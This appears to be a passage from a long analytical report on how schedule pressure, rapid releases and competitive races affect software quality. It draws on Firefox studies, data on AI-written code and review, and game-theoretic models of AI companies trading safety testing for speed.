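Knowledge seems to help under time pressure, though the evidence is thin. In the 2014 experiment, students who had reviewed requirements before found 5.0 defects under pressure and 4.5 without it, while those with no such experience found 4.0 under pressure and 4.9 without. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and no similar pattern appeared for test cases. Mäntylä and colleagues also cite a study in which time pressure reduced the quality of chess masters' moves less than that of weaker players' moves. But in a software maintenance experiment by Ramanujan and colleagues, pressure sped up people with little knowledge by 16 percent and people with more by only 6 percent. That result concerns speed, so it doesn't directly contradict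 the others, but it makes it harder to defend a simple rule that experts handle pressure better.

Unallocated buffer time is a more practical protection, since a company can schedule it. Staudenmayer and colleagues studied a large software company that stopped coding every few weeks and left the next period free of assigned tasks. Teams used it to review their work and deal with unexpected changes. According to Kuutila and colleagues, teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. The benefit to quality is indirect, because a project that runs on time is less likely to cut testing short.

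Managers can also break up a long deadline. Maruping and colleagues surveyed software teams and found the usual upside-down U, with performance rising and then falling as time pressure increased. The fall disappeared in teams whose managers set interim milestones, coordinated tasks and changed priorities when necessary. The study combined quality and effort into a single performance score, so quality alone may still have fallen. Interim dates are also little use if teams ignore them. In a project that Van Oorschot and colleagues studied, the team let its internal dates slip, which increased the pressure later.

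Leszak and colleagues proposed stricter milestones, where components that had missed the basic reviews and tests would not automatically move to the next stage. This would make skipped work visible before release, but they did not test whether teams under pressure would respect the milestones.

The last protection is a duty to justify decisions in writing. Fehrenbacher and Smith tracked the eye movements of students who were choosing software to buy. Under pressure, the students looked at each piece of information more briefly and felt less confident. Students who were under pressure but also had to write down their reasons searched most thoroughly. The researchers measured what the students looked at, and a more thorough search may not have led to better choices. Buying software also differs from testing it. Still, a written explanation takes much less time than several extra weeks of testing,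 and it could make a hurried team look at results it would otherwise skip. It will help less if the team writes it after deciding to release, because the easiest thing to write then is a defence of that decision.

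## Do faster release cycles produce worse software?

A company can release software often without anyone being in a hurry. The release cycle is the interval between one release and the next, while schedule pressure depends on how much work people have to do in the time available. A team that finishes ten changes a week can release 60 every six weeks or 520 once a year, working at the same pace either way.

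Short cycles can even relieve pressure. A developer with an almost finished feature has a strong reason to squeeze it into this release if the next one is a year away, but she can wait if it is six weeks away. But testers have to repeat some work for every release, such as checking that old features still work. If that takes two weeks, they spend two weeks a year on it with annual releases and about 17 with a six-week cycle.

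Most of the research on this question concerns Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Version 4 came out in March 2011, 14 months after version 3.6. Google's browser, Chrome, was releasing a new version every six weeks and winning over Firefox users, so Mozilla switched to six-week cycles too. Competition therefore helped to speed up releases, as many people fear it does in AI.

### Twelve weeks of testing in a six-week cycle

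Under the new process, each version of Firefox spent six weeks in each of three channels before its public release. Developers added new features in the first, Nightly. The version then moved to Aurora, where Mozilla switched off any feature that needed more work, and then to Beta. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) report in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* that each channel had roughly ten times as many users as the one before, from about 100,000 on Nightly to more than 100 million for the public release.

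*Rapid releases and crashes*, a blog post by a Firefox developer, points out that Aurora and Beta together gave each version 12 weeks of stabilisation, when developers look for faults and fix them instead of adding features. Mozilla fitted 12 weeks into a six-week cycle by overlapping the versions. While version 6 was in Beta, version 7 was in Aurora and version 8 was in Nightly. For any process with a regular cycle like this:

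stabilisation time = interval between releases × versions in stabilisation at once

The time a version spends in testing is roughly the interval between releases multiplied by the number of versions in testing at once. For Firefox, that is six weeks times two, or twelve weeks. Readers can work out the interval from release dates, but not the number of overlapping versions, so they can't tell how long testing took. An AI company that releases a model every two months might have tested each one for a week or for half a year.

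Firefox versions that overlap in development have to share the same testers. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, cites a Mozilla engineer who said that Beta got most of the team's attention, followed by Aurora and then Nightly. Each version therefore got fewer hours of testing than it would have in 12 weeks of undivided attention, but it also contained fewer changes. If a team keeps the same testers and makes the same number of changes per week, the release cycle affects the testing time available for each change only through the checks that testers repeat for every release.

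### About as many faults, but earlier crashes

Khomh and colleagues compared 25 versions of Firefox from the old process with 11 from the new one, including minor updates. For each version, they counted the bugs linked to crash reports and divided by the number of days until the next release. The two groups did not differ significantly in this rate (p = 0.3) or in crashes per day (p = 0.73).

Of the 25 old versions, 23 were minor updates, but comparing them with the major versions in the new process is reasonable because both contained similar amounts of new code. They also had similar numbers of bugs per day, which fits the idea that faults depend on how much code changes and not on how often the company releases it. With only 36 versions, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

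Crashes did come sooner after users started the program, typically after 360 seconds in the new versions compared with 660 seconds in the old ones. The difference was highly significant, and Khomh and colleagues concluded that the bugs in the new versions were more annoying. However, they measured this time only for sessions that ended in a crash, so the result doesn't mean that users had crashes more often. One Mozilla engineer also pointed out that the switch happened to coincide with several large projects, including efforts to reduce memory use and crashes.

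Developers fixed bugs faster in the new versions, in a median of 6 days compared with 16 in the old ones. But they fixed at least half of the reported bugs in almost all the old versions and in none of the new ones. An engineer explained that the harder bugs now got pushed to later releases. This could make fixing look faster than it was, because the median includes only bugs that developers had fixed.

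The developer's blog post also reports 1.8 crashes per 100 daily users for version 3.6.20, 1.6 for 4.0.1, 1.4 for 5.0.1 and 1.6 for 6.0. Robert Kaiser, who monitored Firefox crashes, replied that these figures were too unreliable to compare and that all four versions were about equally stable.

Reopened bugs are another possible sign of haste, because they show that an earlier fix didn't work. *Do Rapid Releases Affect Bug Reopening?* (Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt, 2014) compared two releases from the old process with 17 from the new one. The share of fixed bugs that developers reopened rose from 12.6 to 13.5 percent, a relative increase of about 7 percent.

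Souza and colleagues tried three times to answer this question, with varying knowledge of Mozilla's release process, and got contradictory results. Mozilla's developers told them that the process for handling bad fixes had changed in 2011. Before then, developers reopened a bug report if the fix failed its automated tests. From 2011, they removed the faulty code and marked the bug as resolved only after a fix passed. The number of reopened reports could therefore fall even if developers made just as many bad fixes, so Souza and colleagues also counted fixes that developers had removed.

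Souza, Chavez and Bittencourt note in a later paper, *Rapid Releases and Patch Backouts* (2015), that significant changes to the release process accompanied the switch. A rise of less than one percentage point could easily come from those changes rather than the shorter cycle.

### Fewer tests, repeated more often

Mäntylä and colleagues studied how Mozilla tested its software. They collected 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests from Litmus, the system where Mozilla's staff and volunteers recorded their tests from 2006 to 2012. Most of the tests were manual and had written steps, such as visiting two websites and then pressing the Back button twice.

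| Measure | Old process | Six-week cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests per major version | Up to about 1,100 | 270, falling to about 100 |
| Testers on the version with the most | 1,900 | 34 |
| Operating systems tested per major version | 12 to 17 | Usually 9 |
| Average time from test to release, as a share of the cycle | 36 percent | 20 percent |

Testing became narrower but more intensive. The Mozilla engineer said the team had to "cut the fat" and concentrate on the areas most likely to fail, and thought this was a strength of the new process. That may be right, since about 98 percent of the test runs in Litmus passed and many of the old tests probably found few defects. But the team also ran almost the same tests from one release to the next, and repeated tests get worse at finding new defects.

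The loss of volunteers looks more serious. The engineer said that short cycles made it harder to build a community of testers as varied as Firefox's users, so Mozilla often didn't hear about problems until after release. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors to keep up. But Litmus did not record all testing. Mozilla had automated its tests of different language versions and moved them out of Litmus, and millions of Beta users could report bugs without running a Litmus test.

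Testing also moved closer to the release date. Including test versions, the median cycle was 26 days in the old process and 7 in the new one. The average test therefore ran about nine days before release in the old process and a day and a half before in the new one, which left less time to fix any defects. But testing was also steadier throughout the year. When Mäntylä and colleagues asked about the shift, the engineer could not confirm it and said that testing "has always been and will always be deadline oriented".

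Mäntylä and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the new process from the effects of shorter cycles and the passage of time. The shorter cycles explained the rise in daily test runs. After these adjustments, the new process was still associated with fewer testers and fewer different tests.

Mozilla therefore cut the range of its manual tests considerably without a clear rise in faults. The tests it dropped may have been nearly useless, or the larger and more orderly system of release channels may have caught the faults they would have found. Faults that the crash data don't show may also have increased, such as features giving wrong results without crashing.

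Few other projects have millions of people willing to use unfinished versions. In *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?*, Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues (2021) studied 420 open-source projects with a median of ten days between releases. They found no significant relationship between cycle length and how quickly developers fixed bugs, what share they fixed, or how many bugs survived from one release to the next. They did not measure how many bugs the developers created. Edbert and colleagues also found that release schedules did not explain the patterns of technical debt in the projects they studied.

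The projects that Jansen and colleagues studied could generally choose their own release cycles, and they presumably chose ones they could manage. A company that has to match a rival's release dates has less choice. Mozilla had to match a rival, but it reorganised its whole process to do so. One of its engineers recalled that the first few releases were painful because the team had little time to prepare.

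### Ship now, patch later

Frequent updates make it tempting to release a product with faults and repair them afterwards. Whether this is sensible depends on how much damage the faults do in the meantime:

harm from a fault = harm per day × days until users have the repair + harm that no repair can undo

This approach suits a web browser fairly well. Firefox sends Mozilla a report when it crashes, so developers find out quickly, and the user usually has to do little more than restart the browser. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* found that users also moved to new versions faster after the switch. But if someone steals a password or a private photograph through a security hole, an update can't undo the theft. A company can quickly repair an AI model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o in 2025, but a model that people have already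 downloaded is much harder to recall.

Users may also wait weeks for a fix that developers finish quickly. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) found that 98 percent of the fixed issues in rapid-release Firefox missed at least one release before reaching users. The overlapping channels help explain this, because a fix that enters Nightly normally spends 12 weeks in Aurora and Beta. The median of 6 days to fix a bug does not include this wait.

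Mozilla lets developers "uplift" an urgent patch by skipping release channels, and each skipped channel removes six weeks of stabilisation. Castelluccio, An and Khomh (2017), in *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?*, studied 7,267 uplift requests made over two years. The share of approved patches that caused new faults was 8.8 percent for those sent to Aurora, 8.3 percent for those sent to Beta and 7.9 percent for those sent straight to the public release.

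Surprisingly, the patches with the least time for stabilisation did no worse than the others. Mozilla's release managers were stricter about what they let into the later channels, and after the middle of the Beta period they accepted only patches for serious problems. This selection could have offset the extra risk. Castelluccio and colleagues give no comparable figure for patches that went through every channel, so their results don't show how much of the 8 percent comes from rushing.

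Faulty patches tended to be much larger than clean ones, with a median of 108 lines compared with 27 in the public release. Faulty patches to Aurora and Beta also tended to come from more experienced developers. The release managers guessed that Mozilla gives these developers the hardest problems, and one said that calling in "the big guns" was a warning sign.

Suppose 8 percent of urgent patches each cause one new fault that needs another urgent patch. Then 100 patches will lead to about nine more (8 + 0.64 + 0.05 and so on), which is a manageable amount of extra work. If half of the patches caused a new fault, 100 would lead to another 100. A team that is too rushed to test its repairs could move towards that higher rate.

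Bugs may also become more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a program, a common view that Jansen and colleagues repeat, citing work from 1988. The Firefox studies don't test this, because they timed repairs in days and did not record the work involved, which may be only an hour for a bug that has waited weeks.

### When AI writes the code

AI tools have recently let developers produce code much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got accepted per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

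Output did double, though it took ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The changes also got larger, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute a gain of about 50 percent to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the researchers could not tell how much of it came from AI.

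AI made code quicker to write, so the shortage of time moved to reviewers. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review made up for much of this decline, rising from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

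Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change, meaning that they undid it, declined slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because engineers would have had to undo a lot of badly broken code. It is much weaker evidence about subtle faults. Developers revert a change only if someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response:

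share reverted = share faulty × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults undone

Suppose developers make 100 changes, 4 of which are faulty, and they notice and undo half of the faulty ones. They revert two changes, and two faults remain. Now suppose that output doubles to 200 changes, 5 percent are faulty, and developers notice and undo only 40 percent of those. They revert four changes, and six faults remain. The share of changes reverted is still 2 percent, but the number of remaining faults has tripled.

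These numbers are invented, and automated reviewers may catch as many faults as the humans they replaced. But even if quality stays the same, twice as many changes will contain twice as many faults. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by about 40 percent, although total output rose faster. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their previous level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Some of these fixes could have corrected faults in the new code, but others may have cleared a backlog of old bugs that developers finally had time for.

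He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix problems caused by AI-written changes. In the two weeks after one of these changes, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code than to submit a new feature. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses faults that someone else fixed or that took longer than two weeks to appear. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often.

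Human code review has also declined at AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024, but the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent for those with no sign of AI use. Part of the fall might be because AI tools can write long, repetitive code that needs fewer comments per line. Some pull requests with no sign of AI use were probably AI-assisted as well.

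Automated review doesn't seem to have relieved reviewers of the extra volume. In the survey and interviews reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), almost all developers had used AI for review, but those who used it still struggled with the number of AI-written changes. The interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and track which code humans no longer read.

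## When does it pay to cut a corner instead of missing the date?

People who can't do good work by a deadline can either admit it or hide it. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from a society of management scientists, describes developers who were running late on the software for a new factory. They took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. The software crashed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

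These developers knew exactly what they were doing, so theories about how haste clouds judgement don't explain their choice, but incentives might. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, who told the story, modelled such choices mathematically in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001) and concluded that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines more aggressively.

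### Two developers and one manager

Two developers work for the same manager, and each has a task with a deadline. Each deadline has an independent probability p of being unrealistic, meaning that it leaves too little time to do the task well. Each developer knows only whether her own deadline is realistic. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time. One with an unrealistic deadline can either report a delay and do good work late, or take a shortcut and finish on time. The manager can't detect shortcuts.

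The developers face three possible penalties:

- C is the harm to a developer's career if she is late and the other is not.
- Q1 is what each of them loses if one takes a shortcut, because bad software hurts the company's image.
- Q2 is what each of them loses if both take shortcuts.

In *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) describe the full game and then test it. They assume that C > Q2 > Q1.

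Suppose that Ana has an unrealistic deadline and that Beth always reports her delays. If Ana reports hers too, she pays C only if Beth is on time, which has probability 1 − p. A shortcut would cost Ana Q1 for certain. Honesty is therefore her best choice only if:

(1 − p)C ≤ Q1, or p ≥ 1 − Q1/C

Beth faces the same choice, so above this threshold mutual honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only her own choice.

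Basten and colleagues used Q1 = 2, Q2 = 3 and C = 4, which puts the threshold at 0.5. At p = 0.4, Ana loses 2.4 on average from an honest delay and 2 from a shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. At p = 0.9, she loses only 0.4 on average from the delay, because Beth is probably late too and there is little stigma in being late when everyone usually is.

All this assumes that Beth is honest. If she takes a shortcut whenever her deadline is unrealistic, she is never late, and Ana pays C for certain if she reports a delay. She also pays Q1 if Beth has taken a shortcut:

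Ana's penalty for honesty = C + pQ1

Ana's penalty for a shortcut = pQ2 + (1 − p)Q1

The penalty for a shortcut can't be more than Q2, which is less than C, so taking the shortcut always leads to a smaller loss. At p = 0.9, Ana loses 2.9 if she takes it and 5.8 if she is honest. Mutual shortcuts therefore remain an equilibrium however common unrealistic deadlines are.

Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.4, each developer does better by taking shortcuts whatever the other does, yet each loses an average of 1.44 per task if both take shortcuts and only 0.96 if both are honest. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both developers do best if both are honest, but one who can't trust the other to be honest does better by taking shortcuts.

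Austin assumed that developers above the threshold would settle on honesty. The share of tasks with a shortcut would then rise in step with p and drop to zero at the threshold. But with these penalties, in a single round at p = 0.6, Ana should report a delay only if she is at least 87 percent sure that Beth is honest. That minimum falls to 64 percent at p = 0.9, and it would still be 60 percent if every deadline were unrealistic. So shortcuts could easily persist well above the threshold.

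### What 172 students did

Basten and colleagues ran two experiments with students on a software development course in Germany. In the first, 48 students played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another, and only chose between a delay and a shortcut. In the second, 124 students played 11 rounds and also did small web-page tasks. Each student played at a single value of p and learned after each round whether the partner had delivered good quality.

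| Experiment | p | Chose quality when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks | Austin's prediction for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 24.6% | 29.9% | 40% |
| First | 0.6 | 58.0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| First | 0.75 | 56.3% | 32.8% | 0% |
| First | 0.9 | 78.7% | 19.1% | 0% |
| Second | 0.4 | 42.5% | 26.1% | 40% |
| Second | 0.5 | 55.4% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Second | 0.7 | 62.9% | 27.0% | 0% |
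| Second | 0.9 | 60.3% | 36.1% | 0% |

Students with an unrealistic deadline chose quality more often when such deadlines were common. But shortcuts didn't disappear at the theoretical threshold, and Basten and colleagues concluded that the real one is higher.

The reported differences between the groups are highly significant, but the test treats 1,524 decisions by 48 students as independent. A student who chooses honesty in one round will probably choose it again in the next. A second test avoids most of this problem by comparing pairs of students and looking for a steady trend. In the first experiment, the trend was clear with the second partner (p = 0.023 over all rounds) but less clear with the first (p = 0.105). The second experiment showed no significant trend (p = 0.173).

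Software users care about how many tasks contain a shortcut, not how often developers resisted the temptation to take one. Aggressive deadlines create more temptation. In the second experiment, students took 127 shortcuts in 352 tasks at p = 0.9 and 92 in the same number of tasks at p = 0.4, a difference of 38 percent. Basten and colleagues define the rate of shortcuts as a share of all deadline situations and write that it was lower above the threshold in this experiment. By their own counts, it was higher, and only the number of shortcuts per unrealistic deadline was lower.

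The first experiment fits the theory better. Shortcuts were least common at p = 0.9, and almost everyone in that group chose quality after changing partners. But the group had only 12 students, and being late alone cost them 20 cents each time, a much smaller loss than a promotion. In a test session, Basten and colleagues had also tried penalties of 1, 2 and 3, for which the threshold is two-thirds. Those players didn't settle on honesty even at p = 0.9, so the researchers chose penalties that made honesty easier.

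Generous deadlines were not tested in either experiment. If only one deadline in ten were unrealistic, at most 10 percent of tasks could contain a shortcut of this kind, even if developers took one at every chance. Every group in the table had a higher rate than that. With generous deadlines, developers may slow down or add features nobody needs, but a manager who cares about quality would find no reason in these experiments to prefer unrealistic ones.

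Austin advised keeping two sets of dates, one for planning that allows extra time and one for developers that allows too little. This seems unlikely to work for long in a team that talks openly, because the developers would learn about the planning dates.

Derek Jones, who writes the blog *The Shape of Code*, thinks the analysis has no practical use because nobody has reasonable estimates of the penalties. That seems too harsh, since the threshold shows what a manager could change without knowing the numbers. One option is to reduce C by not punishing people who report delays. Jones himself suggests regular code reviews, which make it more likely that someone will notice a lone shortcut. If D is the expected penalty for getting caught, the threshold becomes:

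p ≥ 1 − (Q1 + D)/C

With the penalties from the experiments and D = 1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. But rushed teams need this protection most, and they may have the least of it because they often cut back on code review.

### From two developers to several companies

The same game can describe companies that release AI models. Neither Austin nor Basten and colleagues applied it that way, so what follows is an untested extension of their work.

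Suppose two companies have each planned a release date. With probability p, a company can't finish its safety evaluation in time and must either delay the model or cut the evaluation short. If it is late and its rival is on time, it loses C in customers and investment. Each company loses Q1 if one of them releases a badly tested model and Q2 if both do, for instance through public distrust or new regulation. As before, delay is an equilibrium only if p is at least 1 − Q1/C.

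With more companies, the result depends on how many rivals have to be on time before lateness hurts. Suppose that being later than any one rival costs the full C. A late company avoids the penalty only if all n − 1 rivals are late too, which has probability p^(n−1) if they are all honest. The condition becomes:

(1 − p^(n−1))C ≤ Q1, or p ≥ (1 − Q1/C)^(1/(n−1))

If Q1 is half of C, the threshold is 0.5 for two companies, 0.71 for three and 0.84 for five, so honest delay gets harder to sustain as more companies join. But if the cost of lateness is proportional to the share of rivals that are on time, the expected cost is (1 − p)C for any number of companies, and the threshold stays at 0.5.

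For example, if a late release costs a company $500 million and a shortcut brings a 2 percent chance of a scandal costing it $5 billion, the shortcut's expected cost (Q1) is $100 million, a fifth of the cost of delay (C). With two companies, delay is then an equilibrium only if at least 80 percent of planned dates are unrealistic. With five, at least 95 percent must be. If the scandal also did $50 billion of harm to the public, the result would be the same unless the company had to pay for that harm.

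Austin's remedy has no obvious counterpart here, because no manager sets the dates for all the companies. But the companies' delays needn't be independent. A late company cares about the chance that its rivals are late too, and a shared cause of delay increases that chance. If a rule held every company to the same minimum testing window, a company that lost a month to the rule would know that its rivals had lost a month too.

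The game leaves out a good deal:

- Companies choose their own dates and can keep them secret. A company that never announced a date can slip by a month without anyone calling it late.
- Lateness and shortcuts both come in degrees. Losing a day of testing is not like losing all of it.
- Companies release models repeatedly, so they can build up trust or retaliate.
- The game has no leader or laggard, whereas *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links risk-taking to position in the race.

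### A race that skill or recklessness can win

The best-known formal model of an AI race deals with some of these problems by letting safety vary and by giving the prize to whoever finishes first. It comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

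score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

Suppose first that teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team has also made its own AI more dangerous, which matters only if it wins, so the cost is the same tiny amount times 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

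se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can match its score by choosing s − Δ. The runner-up gains from this if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps its safety level from going above Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity (e = 1), it accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster.

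In a third case, each team knows only its own capability. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this result to argue that AI developers should promise to donate part of any extremely large profit. Losing would then hurt less, which has the same effect in the model as lower enmity.

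Adding teams usually increases the risk, but with μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces it slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that giving teams information made the race more dangerous. In all their cases, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then can't tell when cutting safety would change who wins. This finding depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, and later models with repeated choices give a different result.

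Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race in many steps, with developers copying whichever strategy earns most. Skipping precautions multiplies a developer's speed by s (a different s from Armstrong's) but brings a probability of losing everything in a setback. If the prize is close and large, two developers who both skip precautions win it s times as fast but may lose it. They are worse off than two careful ones if:

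risk of setback > 1 − 1/s

But careful behaviour spreads only if:

risk of setback > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 appears because a careless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one, while two developers of the same kind split it. Added across both kinds of opponent, a careless developer gets one and a half prizes and a careful one gets half a prize, before allowing for speed and setbacks. If skipping precautions makes development 50 percent faster, developers would do better if they were all careful when the risk is above 33 percent, but they become careful only when it is above 78 percent. Han and colleagues argue for regulation only between these two limits, and think it could do harm below the lower one. That follows if only the developers' own payoffs matter, but an AI disaster could also harm other people.

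### Models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

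Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, leave out spending on safety. Two firms choose only how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

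- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanently keeping level with safety research is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, only the cautious strategy is an equilibrium.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The middle range resembles Austin's game above its threshold. Both firms would prefer that both be cautious, but a firm that slows down against a rival that never does only gives up the lead.

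In this model, firms can watch each other and respond, so the prospect of setting off a race deters a firm from speeding up. Secrecy weakens that deterrent, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, firms stay cautious only if a rival would find out soon enough, or if the hazard can grow large enough. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms choose repeatedly, which fits AI companies better than a single choice would, since these companies release new models often and can study each other's products. But the models that matter here are the unreleased ones, which are much harder for rivals to observe.

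Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified such a race between three companies, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power each company could use to make models more capable, at the level that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

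Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend the assumed half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how much companies might gain from a common rule if the scenario is right, but it can't show that they race.

According to the University of Chicago article, one firm that credibly commits to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. Gan finds this may not help much. When one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, but the common rule would reduce it by about four times as much.

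Devoting more computing power to safety also reduces risk less than one might expect. In the main version of Gan's model, each company devotes a fixed 5 percent of its computing power to safety. If every company must devote 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, but the companies raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised controls and audits but no limit on speed. Audits could reduce the risk, but the companies would have as much reason to race as before.

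### How much speed does safety cost?

Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down, but they measure the cost differently.

| Model | What safety costs |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each unit of safety takes one unit off the team's score |
| Han and colleagues | Developers who take precautions give up a speed advantage of s |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources spent on safety are not available for speed |
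| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms reduce risk only by advancing more slowly |
| Gan | Computing power used for safety is not available for research or customers |

None of these models estimates this cost from records of real projects. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it an "alignment tax" and argues that countries will refuse to accept it if they think coming second would be an infinite loss. The size of the tax hardly matters in that case, but it does matter in the other models, and software research provides some evidence about it.

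First, each added precaution probably doesn't slow a team by the same amount. Mäntylä and Itkonen's results suggest that the first hours of testing find far more defects than the later ones. Suppose that safety in the Armstrong model works like this, so that complete safety still lowers a team's score by one unit but half safety lowers it by only a quarter of a unit (s² instead of s). With five teams, full enmity, μ = 1 and no information, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 68 percent, because dropping the most basic precautions now adds too little to a team's score to be worth the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it rises from zero to 29 percent, because dropping the last precautions now adds more to the score. Diminishing returns therefore give teams in a fierce race more reason to keep basic testing, but they also make teams in a mild race more likely to skip thorough testing.

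Second, testing can delay a release by less time than the testing itself takes. If an AI company can test a model, or an early checkpoint of it, while other work continues, as Mozilla did with Firefox, much of its safety evaluation may require people and computing power but add few days to the schedule. Some quality work saves time, since poor quality is a common cause of late software. Skipping such work would make a company slower and less safe, so a race would give it no reason to do so.

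Third, the time that safety work takes matters only in relation to how far apart the rivals are. If an AI model takes 26 weeks to develop, including three weeks of safety evaluation, skipping the evaluation makes development about 13 percent faster. In Han's model, where rivals are equally skilled and the faster one takes the whole prize, companies would skip the evaluation for this small advantage unless doing so brought a risk of setback above 70 percent.

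The Armstrong model gives a very different answer. Suppose the three weeks are enough for complete safety, which is optimistic, and differences in skill can put companies up to 26 weeks apart. Then μ is 26/3, or about 8.7, and skill affects who wins far more than cutting safety does. With three companies, full enmity and no information about capabilities, nobody cuts safety. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts safety only when the runner-up is less than three weeks behind, and the chance of disaster is about 16 percent.

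To properly estimate the harm from cutting testing short, researchers would need to count the defects that escaped from real projects that differ in testing time but little else. The estimate would still be in defects found per week, and nobody yet knows how to convert that into a probability of disaster.

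## What do other races and deadlines show about quality?

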